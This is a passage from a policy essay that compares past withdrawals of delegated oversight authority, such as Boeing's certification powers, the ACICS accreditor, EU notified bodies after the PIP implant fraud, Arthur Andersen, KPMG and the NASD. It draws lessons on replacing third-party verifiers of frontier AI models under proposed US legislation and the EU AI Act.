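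The FAA's first attempt to return the authority to Boeing went badly. In August 2023, after more than 900 inspections, FAA managers asked their superiors to let Boeing issue certificates again, and the official who drafted the request said that quality had steadily improved. The Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) analysed the same official's data and found that the average number of faults per 737 inspection had risen by about 0.09 a month, or nearly three faults per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. FAA inspectors may simply have become better at finding faults, but the data did not show that quality had improved.

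The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning the authority but could not produce them. The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating complaints that Boeing had pressured its inspectors. The FAA had closed 14 of 34 such complaints, after an average of 335 days. Senior officials had not yet decided on the request when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, two months after Boeing delivered the aircraft.

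The second attempt went much better. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, so the agency could compare what each side's inspectors found on the same production lines (FAA 2025). After eight months of comparable results, the FAA let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA 2026), and that arrangement is still in place. Boeing had been without full authority for six years and eight months on the 737 MAX and almost four and a half years on the 787.

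The FAA learned more from alternating weeks with Boeing's inspectors than it would have from a clean record, and a supervisor of AI verifiers could copy the idea. But Boeing's inspectors knew about the comparison, so they showed only that they could match the FAA while it was watching. The FAA's announcement gave no figures for how closely they did so. The inspectors will also have more to do than before, because the FAA has raised the limit it set on 737 MAX production after the Alaska Airlines accident from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

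Congress and the FAA also tried to repair the arrangement without ending it. In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes with a law requiring the FAA to limit companies' interference with the employees who represent the agency. The law also led to an expert review of Boeing's delegation. The FAA's page *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) lists 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted all 53.

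### The college accreditor that lost recognition twice

American students can use federal grants and loans only at colleges accredited by an agency that the Education Department recognises. These agencies are private and rely largely on fees from the colleges they judge. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which specialised in for-profit colleges, had accredited campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute. These two chains closed suddenly in 2015 and 2016, leaving tens of thousands of students stranded. Taxpayers were still paying for this in August 2022, when the department cancelled nearly $4 billion of loans to former ITT students, according to Higher Ed Dive.

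Education Department staff and an independent advisory committee both recommended ending ACICS's recognition in 2016. A senior official agreed in September, and Secretary John King confirmed the decision on 12 December. At the time, ACICS oversaw 237 institutions with about 361,000 students. The institutions had eighteen months to find another accreditor, the longest period the statute allows (Cooley, *ED Senior Department Official Terminates Federal Recognition of ACICS*, 2016). A lawsuit would not pause that period unless a judge ordered it.

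ACICS sued, and in March 2018, with less than three of the colleges' eighteen months left, a federal judge sent the decision back to the department to consider further evidence. By then Betsy DeVos had replaced King, and she restored ACICS's recognition later that year. The judge had not ordered her to, and she could have reached the same conclusion as King after considering the evidence, so the change of government probably mattered more than the ruling. But the gap in the department's record gave her the opportunity to reverse his decision.

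ACICS's recovery did not last. In 2020 *USA Today* investigated a South Dakota university that ACICS had accredited and could not confirm that it had any students, teachers or classrooms. In January 2021 staff at the U.S. Department of Education again recommended ending ACICS's recognition. According to the department's account of the case, the advisory committee agreed in March and a senior official in June, ACICS appealed, and Deputy Secretary Cindy Marten made the final decision to end recognition on 19 August 2022, nineteen months after the staff report. Marten relied on ACICS's continuing failure to meet the department's standards, such as having enough resources and expert staff, and not on the scandals of 2015 and 2016. That was sensible, because a shortage of qualified staff is easier to prove than responsibility for a college's collapse.

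Ferguson (2022) reports that only 27 colleges, with 3,800 students, were affected this time. ACICS put its membership at 44 institutions, a figure that may include colleges outside the federal aid programmes. The colleges again had eighteen months, but with conditions. Within thirty days they had to submit plans for students to finish their courses elsewhere if the college closed. They could enrol only students who could finish in time, and they had to post financial guarantees. ACICS (2022) announced on 6 September that it would not appeal and would dissolve.

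Comparing the two sets of numbers suggests that the accreditor lost most of its institutions because of the first withdrawal, even though DeVos reversed it. Some of the 237 institutions closed, but many others had moved to another accreditor and had no reason to come back. A college that depended on federal aid could not risk its income on the outcome of a lawsuit. When there are credible alternatives to a body, a supervisor can therefore drive away its members by announcing a deadline. This is useful when the body deserves it, but a court may be unable to rescue a body that did nothing wrong.

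### Breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In the European Union, medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body before they go on sale. Most notified bodies are private firms. National authorities designate and monitor them, but a manufacturer chooses one from any member state and pays it for the assessment. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

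PIP declared that it filled its implants with medical silicone, but for years it filled many of them with industrial silicone. The European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014) explains that the fraud survived so long because nobody tested the implants in a laboratory and the notified body always told PIP when its auditors were coming. The law allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits, but none had ever made one. American inspectors had found serious manufacturing faults at PIP's factory as early as 2000, though in a different type of implant.

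The French medicines regulator eventually noticed that PIP's implants were rupturing unusually often. It recalled them on 29 March 2010, by which time up to 400,000 women worldwide may have received them. The EU's scientific advisers later found no convincing medical reason to remove intact implants. For four years, though, women had to choose between another operation and keeping an implant filled with an unapproved material, while governments gave them conflicting advice.

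TÜV Rheinland kept its designation. A French appeal court had cleared it of wrongdoing by July 2015, which the trade press reported as good news (Yeo, 2015, *EU notified body numbers still yet to bottom out*). France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021, eleven years after the recall. Part of the reason for the inaction may be that German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland, while most of the women lived in France, Britain, Spain and Latin America. The government that could withdraw the designation was therefore not the one under the most pressure to do so.

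The EU instead changed how all notified bodies were inspected. In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed that auditors from several countries would inspect the bodies together, which made it harder for a national authority to be lenient with its own country's bodies. The auditors had carried out 25 joint inspections in 23 countries by November 2014. The inspections were voluntary at first, and the Commission then continued them under a regulation that made them compulsory.

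The number of notified bodies fell. There were around 80 when the European Commission (2012) proposed new legislation. Yeo counts 73 with authority under the main medical devices directive in mid-2014 and 63 a year later, and says the number in Switzerland, which takes part in the system, fell from five to three. Some bodies left after a bad inspection, some could not meet the stricter rules, and others merged, so the joint inspections caused only part of the decline.

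By 2021 only about twenty bodies had requalified under the 2017 rules, and a backlog followed. In December 2022 the Commission told health ministers that manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications under the new rules and received fewer than 2,000 certificates. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices they used every day, so the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Some devices can therefore stay on sale until 2028, eighteen years after the PIP recall, with certificates from the system that missed the fraud.

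The EU probably ended up with better notified bodies. Its mistake was to raise the standard and cut the number of assessors while increasing the work each certificate required. A government that tightened its rules for AI verifiers after a scandal could easily make the same mistake.

### Arthur Andersen and KPMG

American companies that sell shares to the public must have an independent accounting firm audit the accounts they file with the SEC. These firms are private, and the companies they audit pay them. In 2001 five firms audited nearly all of the largest companies.

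One of them, Arthur Andersen, audited Enron, an energy company that hid its debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents that autumn as the SEC began to investigate. Andersen had already paid $7 million in June 2001 to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, which had greatly overstated its profits. The settlement let Andersen continue auditing.

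The Justice Department, not the SEC, brought the criminal case that put Andersen out of business. It indicted the firm in March 2002 for obstructing justice, and clients started to leave before the trial. A jury convicted the firm in June. SEC rules suspend any accountant with a felony conviction, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August, less than eight months after it had admitted the shredding. This was by far the fastest withdrawal of the five cases.

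The transition went surprisingly smoothly for Andersen's clients. If a company lost Andersen partway through an audit, the SEC let it file unaudited accounts on time and audited ones up to sixty days later. Almost all of Andersen's biggest clients moved to one of the other four firms, and in many cases their auditors moved with them. But the collapse also affected the roughly 28,000 people who had worked for Andersen in the United States, few of whom had ever dealt with Enron. In May 2005, when the firm was already gone, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction because the judge had misdirected the jury.

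Three months later, prosecutors had to decide what to do about KPMG, one of the four surviving firms. KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade tax with shelters that created at least $11 billion in false losses. The Justice Department filed a charge but agreed to drop it if KPMG paid $456 million, restricted its tax business and accepted an outside monitor. The Attorney General said at the time that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent employees and even the national economy. KPMG complied, and a judge dismissed the charge in January 2007.

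There were other reasons for leniency. KPMG had confessed, the misconduct was in its tax business rather than its audits, and the Supreme Court had just thrown out the Andersen verdict. But prosecutors could hardly ignore how few large audit firms were left. A 2003 study by the Government Accountability Office found that the four firms audited companies responsible for 99% of public companies' sales. An accounting firm also cannot audit a company to which it sells certain other services, so with three firms left, some large companies might have had only one eligible auditor or none.

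If *n* firms share the work equally and one disappears, each of the others has to take on 1/(*n* − 1) more. The increase is 25% with five firms, 33% with four, 50% with three and 100% with two. Each withdrawal therefore makes the next one harder unless new firms enter the market. None did in auditing, so Andersen's collapse gave the remaining four firms some protection that no legislator had intended.

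### The SEC and the NASD

In the early 1990s, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, both regulated brokers and owned the Nasdaq stock market. Dealers on Nasdaq earned the difference between the prices at which they bought and sold shares.

William Christie and Paul Schultz, two finance professors, studied the 1991 prices of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Dealers could quote in eighths of a dollar. For 70 of the stocks, they almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, so the smallest gap between buying and selling prices was 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares would pay an extra $125. The professors thought this was hard to explain without some kind of agreement between dealers. Newspapers reported their findings in May 1994, and dealers in several of the largest companies' stocks began using odd eighths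 almost immediately.

The SEC opened an investigation that year and published its conclusions in August 1996. It found that the NASD had seen signs of the practice years earlier without investigating properly, and that dealers had too much influence over how it disciplined them. The law allowed the SEC to suspend the NASD's registration for up to a year or revoke it, but the SEC chose to censure the association instead. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement, and to fill at least half the seats on its board with people from outside the industry. It had already begun to separate its regulatory arm from the stock market, on the advice of a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman.

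Revoking the NASD's authority was never realistic, because it oversaw more than 5,000 firms and about half a million salespeople, and no other association could have taken them on. The SEC once had some fallback capacity, because it directly regulated brokers who chose not to join the NASD. In 1983 Congress closed that programme, presumably to avoid duplication, and required those brokers to join. When the SEC was investigating the NASD thirteen years later, it had no working alternative to it.

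The outcome was still fairly good. In 1997 new SEC rules required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price, and Christie, Schultz and three colleagues found that the gap between buying and selling prices fell by about 30%. The SEC's own rules probably did more for investors than the reorganisation of the NASD. So a supervisor that cannot replace a body may be able to fix the worst of the damage itself, if it has kept the power to write rules.

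### The cases against the four tests

The table applies the four tests of a usable power of withdrawal, and lists decisions separately where the answers differed within an industry. The entries involve some judgement, especially in the columns on replacements and willingness.

| Case | Legal power? | Learned in time? | Replacement? | Willing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, final certificates | Yes | No, after two crashes | Yes, FAA inspectors | Yes, after the crashes | Withdrawn in 2019 and 2022, returned in full in 2026 |
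| Boeing, whole designation | Yes | General warnings, but not about MCAS | No | No | Renewed in 2025 |
| ACICS, 2016 | Yes, but the record had a gap | No, after two large chains failed | Yes, other accreditors | Until the government changed | Restored in 2018 |
| ACICS, 2022 | Yes | Partly, with few students left | Yes | Yes | Ended for good |
| TÜV Rheinland | Yes | No, after years of fraud | Yes, dozens of bodies | No | Kept its designation |
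| Arthur Andersen | Yes, through a conviction | No, after Enron failed | Yes, four firms | Prosecutors were | Stopped public audits within eight months |
| KPMG | Yes, through a conviction | No, after years of tax evasion | Barely, three firms | No | Payment and a monitor |
| NASD | Yes | No, two professors found the evidence | No | No | Censure and restructuring |

The legal power to withdraw the delegation existed in every case. That was partly luck, since some overseers lack it; the FTC, for example, cannot replace the horseracing Authority. But the cases suggest that the trouble usually lies in the other three conditions, and that a drafter who spends months on a withdrawal clause and no time on those conditions has misjudged the risk.

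The principals were much worse at finding out about failures. They got the decisive information far more often from crashes, ruptured implants, bankruptcies, journalists and academics than from routine supervision, even though several of them had been inspecting diligently. The FAA audited Boeing and its suppliers more than 300 times in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, when its own rules required 54 audits. But its inspectors mostly visited on weekday day shifts and chose what to look at partly from their own experience, so the extra audits added less than one would expect from their number.

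In most of the cases, principals that could replace a body were willing to end its authority, and no principal without a replacement did so. TÜV Rheinland is an exception, since the German authorities did nothing even though there were dozens of other notified bodies. Having a replacement seems to make withdrawal possible without making it likely.

Eight decisions are not enough to prove that the lack of a replacement caused the reluctance. Andersen and KPMG are the closest to a controlled comparison, because the same department dealt with two similar firms three years apart, and the number of firms had changed in between. But the two firms had committed different offences, and the first case had influenced how prosecutors thought about the second.

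### How far frontier AI resembles these industries

AI verifiers would most resemble these other bodies in the number of firms, their funding and their supervisor's staffing. At first, probably only two or three firms will be able to do the hardest tests, which makes the market more like auditing in 2005 than college accreditation in 2016. Verifiers would also depend on fees from the companies they assess, as auditors, accreditors and notified bodies do. Their supervisor may be as thinly staffed as the FAA office that oversaw Boeing.

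Boeing's own employees certified its aircraft, whereas the FRONTIER Act and SB 813 would use outside organisations, so Boeing is more like a developer that assesses its own models and reports the results. Like outside verifiers, though, Boeing's employees learned things the government did not. They did not report the simulator test because no rule required them to. The FRONTIER Act's duty to refer an imminent danger within 72 hours is an improvement, but someone with a test result like Boeing's might not think the danger is imminent. A verifier should have to report any result that contradicts an assumption in the developer's safety case, even if nobody thinks it is urgent.

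Frontier AI is harder to regulate than these industries in at least three ways. The first is that a rare AI catastrophe may come without a series of earlier failures to warn the regulator. Regulators can count plane crashes and implant ruptures, and the French regulator found the PIP implant fraud because it saw enough ruptures to notice a trend.

Regulators could also stop the damage once they understood it. They grounded every 737 MAX within days of the second crash and took PIP's implants off the market. Nobody could withdraw an AI model from use this way once its weights were public.

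These timetables would not suit AI licensing either. Eighteen months is a reasonable time for a college to change accreditors, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time. Even Andersen's eight months would be too slow if the departing verifier's approvals stayed in force throughout.

A frontier supervisor's task would be easier in some ways, since it might have to move only five developers, while the Education Department had to move 237 institutions. It could speak to each developer on the first day and assign it a new verifier by name. The difficulty would be the months a new team needs to understand each developer's systems. The FAA had less of this problem because its inspectors already knew what a correctly built 737 looked like. Alternating weeks also worked because both sides were counting faults against an approved design. Two AI verifiers could alternate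 too, but if they disagreed, the supervisor would often have no approved design to use in settling the disagreement.

### What the famous cases leave out

The delegated bodies in all five industries are well known because something went badly wrong in public. They are therefore a biased sample of such bodies, and biased in more than one direction.

Famous failures can explain how withdrawing a body's authority goes wrong, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often it does. Suppose that, of 100 failing bodies, supervisors catch 60 early and replace them quietly, 10 end in scandal, and 30 are never discovered. Someone who studied only the scandals would conclude that supervisors always act too late, although they acted in time in 60% of cases. The 10 scandals would look the same if supervisors caught only 30 early and 60 went undiscovered.

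Delegated bodies sometimes lose their authority quietly. Ten notified bodies lost or gave up theirs under the main medical devices directive in the year to July 2015, and hardly anyone outside the industry noticed. In January 2013 the SEC barred Egan-Jones, a small credit rating agency, from issuing officially recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for at least eighteen months, because it had exaggerated its experience in its application. Investors could still use several larger agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had done far more damage by giving top ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008, but both kept their recognition.

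## Carrying out a withdrawal without losing oversight

A supervisor that ends a verifier's designation needs someone else to do the verifier's work from that day on. The verifier may hold the only full record of how several models behaved in testing, and its staff may be the only outsiders with access to the next model.

Take an invented verifier that oversees two of the largest developers. Its supervisor has just found that it reported tests it never ran.

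### The first days

The supervisor should immediately suspend the verifier's power to approve anything new. A verifier that expects to lose its designation has little left to fear, and its clients have good reason to ask for quick approvals while they still can. If the verifier kept its full powers during a month's notice, it could therefore give its worst approvals in that month.

Dismissing the people who monitor a model in use may leave nobody monitoring it. The supervisor can instead freeze approvals and let the monitoring continue, with one of its own officials present, until a successor takes over.

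The supervisor should secure the records on the day it withdraws the authority, before anyone can shred them as Arthur Andersen's staff did. A successor needs the test questions, raw results, rejected drafts and correspondence with the developer, as well as the final reports. Verifiers could deposit copies as they work, so that nobody has to seize the records later. To address developers' worries about spies, the copies could stay on the developer's premises, encrypted with a key that only the supervisor holds.

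A verifier's published reports would not tell its successor enough. METR's October assessment of Anthropic includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. A successor could use the table to decide what to request, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The successor would therefore also need to talk to the people who assessed the evidence, so the law should require a verifier's former staff to help for a few months, with pay.

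The right to access the models should belong to whichever verifier the supervisor names. If access depends on a contract between the developer and the old verifier, it ends with that contract, and the new verifier has to negotiate with a developer that may be slow to agree.

### Approvals the body has already given

If the supervisor cancels every approval, it punishes developers who did nothing wrong and cuts off their customers. If it leaves them all in place, it keeps the decisions that caused the trouble. The European Union's AI Act has a detailed answer for notified bodies, which certify some high-risk AI systems but not frontier models. The main deadlines, as set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36*, are these:

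| Task | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tell clients about a suspension, restriction or withdrawal | The notified body | 10 days |
| Confirm that certificates affected by a suspension pose no risk, and set a timetable for putting things right | The national authority | One month |
| Arrange temporary cover if a suspended body cannot look after its certificates | The company that makes the AI system | Three months |
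| Report on what the change means for existing certificates | The national authority | Three months after announcing the change |
| Finish a new assessment after a withdrawal | The successor | 12 months |

The authority must also make sure the body's files are kept, and must share them with other authorities that ask. It orders the body to suspend or withdraw any certificate it should not have issued.

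The other certificates can stay valid for nine months after a withdrawal if the authority in the company's own country confirms that the system poses no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility for it. The authority can then extend the certificate by three months at a time, for up to twelve months in total. On the natural reading, these extensions are added to the nine months, so a certificate could stay valid for 21 months after its issuer loses its designation.

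The written agreement is the best part of this arrangement because the authority can see from it exactly which systems have a new overseer. But requiring one means that a safe system loses its certificate if every other notified body is too busy to take it on.

Two other features would work badly for frontier AI. The discredited body has to cancel its own bad certificates, but it may refuse, or be unable to because it is bankrupt, so a frontier supervisor should be able to cancel approvals itself. The authority also has to confirm that there is no risk, which nobody could honestly do for a frontier model. It would be better for the supervisor to ask whether the evidence still supports an approval without anything that rests on the verifier's word alone.

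Article 36 has applied since 2 August 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, left it unchanged but postponed the rules for the systems that notified bodies would assess. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly due to a shortage of designated notified bodies. The EU has therefore had little chance to test its careful procedure for replacing these bodies.

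The official text on EUR-Lex makes two other changes for bodies already approved under certain EU product laws. They can assess high-risk AI in those products if they meet some of the AI Act's requirements, but they must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. This is a quick way to find more assessors, though a firm that understands pacemakers, for example, may lack expertise in AI.

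The other change concerns high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Where such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission now entrusts the work to a notified body, and can withdraw the task "with immediate effect" if the body does it badly. The new paragraph has no rule for unfinished assessments. Article 36 may not cover them either, because the body would lose the Commission's work but keep its designation.

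### Moving the developers and checking old work

The supervisor should name a new verifier for each affected developer on the day it suspends the old one. If the developers choose their own replacements, they may pick the most lenient firm left, or two of them may pick a firm that has time for only one.

Developers also need a short grace period when their verifier loses its licence. Without one, a very large developer could almost immediately be in breach of the FRONTIER Act and liable to daily fines. Thirty days would be reasonable. During that time, the developer could keep running its existing models but not release a new one.

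The successor then has to choose which of the old decisions to check. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI took about two person-years, and if each assessment takes that much work, redoing three years of half-yearly reports on two developers would take 24 person-years. Most of those reports will concern models that nobody uses any more. It makes sense to start with the models in use now, then look at approvals that relied on the missing tests, and finally check a random sample of the rest. If the sample turns up more invented results, the successor should check every decision that still matters.

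A suspension should have an end date and published conditions for lifting it. When auditors asked the Federal Aviation Administration for its own, it could not produce them. A suspended verifier could return to one area of risk at a time, with another firm repeating its first few assessments. If the verifier has not met the conditions after, say, six months, the supervisor should close it and let its staff join a successor without penalty. An open-ended suspension is worse than reinstatement or closure, because the good staff will leave and little of the firm will be left to reinstate.

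### Why a body may not believe the threat

A principal will withdraw a designation only if it expects keeping the body to do more harm than the interruption caused by replacing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping a lax verifier until its designation expires adds one percentage point to the chance of a $30 billion accident, an expected harm of $300 million. If replacing the verifier takes three months and delays releases worth $200 million a month, the interruption costs $600 million, and a sensible principal keeps the verifier. If a successor can start in two weeks, the interruption costs about $100 million, and the principal withdraws the designation.

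The verifier can do this arithmetic too. It will be careful only if

probability of detection × probability of withdrawal once detected × loss from withdrawal > gain from laxity

Suppose that laxity would save the verifier $8 million, that losing its designation would cost it $100 million, and that the supervisor would detect the laxity half the time. If the supervisor withdraws the designation in only one detected case out of ten, the expected penalty is:

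0.5 × 0.1 × $100 million = $5 million

The verifier does better by being lax. If the supervisor acts in half of the cases it detects, the expected penalty rises to $25 million and laxity no longer pays. If it detects every case but still acts in only one out of ten, the expected penalty is $10 million, barely more than the gain. This supervisor should therefore spend any additional money on its ability to act. To deter laxity, it needs to withdraw the designation in more than 16% of the cases it detects, and having a successor ready could make that possible even if the successor is never used.

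The $100 million loss may be an overestimate. A firm worth $20 million cannot lose much more than that, so even the more determined supervisor threatens it with an expected loss of only $5 million. A bond of more than $12 million, which the firm would forfeit if its authority were withdrawn, would make up the shortfall. But a large bond would also keep out small nonprofits, which may have the fewest ties to developers. Verifiers also take the threat less seriously if they expect a friendlier government to restore them, as happened with the college accreditor ACICS.

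Assessors can be lax for reasons other than money. Some go easy on people they have worked beside for years, or are tired of arguing. In these cases, a new team might help much more than a bigger penalty.

### One body or three

A principal that relies on a single body has to choose between bad oversight and none if that body does its job badly. If three bodies of equal size share the work, the principal can suspend one and ask each of the others to take on 50% more. That is a large increase, but the two might manage it for a few months.

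With three bodies instead of one, the supervisor can correct a smaller mistake without stopping the other bodies' work, and can compare the bodies with each other. Having three does not make any of them better. If each has a 10% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless rises from 10% with one body to about 27% with three, while the average share of the industry under careless oversight stays at 10%.

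The three verifiers may also be less independent than they look. According to Rep. Trahan's office, verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for it. If all three hired the same laboratory for biology, a mistake by that laboratory would affect all three assessments, and dropping one verifier would not fix it. The supervisor should therefore keep a list of subcontractors and count how many separate teams can do each kind of test.

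The main objection to competition is that developers will shop for leniency, and they probably would if they could choose their verifier freely. Competition also makes laxity more profitable, because a lenient verifier can win clients from its rivals. In the invented example, suppose the gain from laxity rises from $8 million to $20 million. The $25 million expected penalty still deters the verifier, but only just. If the chance of detection falls from 50% to 30%, the expected penalty drops to $15 million and laxity becomes profitable again.

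A supervisor can remove most of that gain by assigning verifiers, or a second one alongside the developer's choice, as ARI suggests. It can also require a developer that wants to switch verifiers to explain why and pass the whole file to the new one. Three bodies with assigned clients are better than one, but three that depend on developers to pick them could easily be worse than a single body with a competent government team ready to step in. A country that cannot control how verifiers are chosen should prefer the single body.

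### How far the technology moves in the meantime

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks mostly involve software, and the best public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set.

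Twelve months contain 3.3 doublings, which is about a tenfold increase. If the trend holds, the same arithmetic gives these results for the stages of a withdrawal:

| Stage | Length | Growth in time horizon | 27 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short suspension | 2 months | 1.5 times | 40 hours |
| Reassessment by a new team | 4 months | 2.2 times | 58 hours |
| Basic life of a certificate under Article 36 | 9 months | 5.7 times | 150 hours |
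| Full withdrawal with appeals | 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
| Time ACICS's colleges had to find a new accreditor | 18 months | 32 times | 860 hours |

The trend may not hold. *METR time horizons*, a post from February 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure implies almost the same rate, so it did not yet show a slowdown.

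*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that margin would mean the horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the analysis could not test.

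A task ten times as long is not always ten times as hard for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Today's best models are far beyond that range, so the finding weakens comparisons with the past more than it weakens forecasts for next year.

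Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, the horizon for real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

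That is a good reason not to read the table as a forecast of what AI will do in an office or a laboratory. But even if horizons grew at a third of the measured speed, they would more than double in a year. A successor that spent twelve months copying its predecessor's tests would finish with tests for models that developers had already replaced. It should start with the newest model and work backwards. To rerun old tests faster, it can use AI, preferably a model from a different developer.

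### Approvals that nobody can take back

Some approvals are much easier to reverse than others. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off, although its customers will suffer. If a developer has published the weights, cancelling the approval only stops it from distributing more copies.

Approval for internal use falls between the two. A developer can stop using a model to write code and run experiments, but by then the model may have helped build its successor. If a supervisor finds that the original approval was wrong, it has to examine the successor as well.

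A verifier should therefore need more evidence to approve a release of weights than to approve a service that the developer can switch off. It could require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a period first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a three-month wait costs the developer $5 million and has a 2% chance of revealing a danger that would have done $1 billion of harm. The wait prevents $20 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs.

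The supervisor could also require approval from two verifiers. If each misses a dangerous weakness 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 1% of the time. Verifiers that use the same tests will do much worse, so the supervisor could ask the second to design its own.

Both methods burden companies that publish their weights, including some small ones, and researchers who depend on open models. Applying them to every model would be excessive. But when a supervisor suspends a verifier, it should at least freeze any release of weights that the verifier has approved but the developer has not yet carried out.

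### What a replacement needs

Reassessing the hypothetical verifier's two clients at two person-years each takes four person-years, so finishing in four months takes twelve people. If a single body had overseen five developers, reassessing them all in the same time would take thirty. At the earlier benchmark of $1 million per engineer, the two teams would cost $12 million and $30 million a year.

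In ordinary years the same people can repeat assessments and plant faults. A sudden withdrawal would take them away from that work for a few months, so the supervisor would check the other verifiers less just when those verifiers were busiest. A few extra staff on call from universities or national laboratories would help.

The federal government is poorly placed to supply such a team. The earlier draft authorised money for CAISI that would easily have covered thirty engineers, but the July bill dropped it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano from CAISI, and expresses doubt that CAISI will function well in the near future. A new office would therefore have to hire its own reserve of engineers while still writing its first rules.

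Some tests for biological or cyber weapons involve classified information, and security clearances can take months. A reserve team without clearances could do only part of the job in the critical weeks after a withdrawal. The supervisor should get the team's members cleared when it recruits them, along with a few people at each of the other verifiers.

The replacement also needs legal powers from its first day, including access to the models and the right to use the old verifier's tests. A private verifier may own its tests and could refuse to share them or demand a high price, so its designation should include a licence for the supervisor and any successor to use them.

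Someone also has to be able to hold back new releases until the replacement verifier has caught up. According to the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill's emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A missing verifier is not in itself such a risk, so the Secretary of Commerce could not issue an order just to gain time. The statute could add an automatic hold of up to thirty days on new releases by any developer whose verifier had lost its licence. Developers would object, with some justification, that the verifier is the one at fault, but the hold would also give them a reason to avoid careless verifiers.

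### The states as a second line of oversight

If a federal verifier fails and its federal supervisor does nothing, a state may still act. In the invented figures, a federal supervisor that detects half of all failures and acts on a tenth of those it detects withdraws a lax verifier's licence 5% of the time. If a state is just as weak but acts independently, the chance that at least one of them withdraws the licence rises to about 9.8%. If either withdrawal would cost the verifier $100 million, the expected penalty rises from $5 million to about $9.8 million, which exceeds the $8 million gain from laxity. In practice, a state might wait for the federal supervisor to act first, which would reduce the benefit.

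Under Article 37 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can itself suspend, restrict or withdraw a notified body's designation if the body no longer meets the requirements and its own country fails to correct the problem. That power would have been useful in the case of TÜV Rheinland, whose national supervisor left its designation in place after the breast implant scandal.

American federal bills have tended to weaken the second line. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June, contained a clause restricting state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

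The sponsors then narrowed the clause. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July bill covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addresses, and this persuaded Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, to support it. States would keep their powers over areas such as child safety, privacy and their own purchases of AI. But they would lose the power to impose new rules on independent verification and incident reporting, the rules that would matter if a federal verifier failed. The clause forbids "new" obligations, yet the sponsor's summary cites existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of its targets. A court would probably have to decide what happens to those laws.

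Timing makes the problem worse. If preemption began when the bill became law, states could be barred from requiring verification for about eighteen months before the federal government required it, given the bill's deadlines for writing the licensing rules and hiring a verifier. One supporter of the July bill, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* goes further and would let states keep full authority until Congress has passed and implemented a strong framework.

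Preempting the states with a single federal test makes sense, as long as the federal office can carry it out. If only a few dozen people can assess a frontier model, several states competing to hire them could leave every supervisor understaffed. Developers might also receive contradictory orders about the same model.

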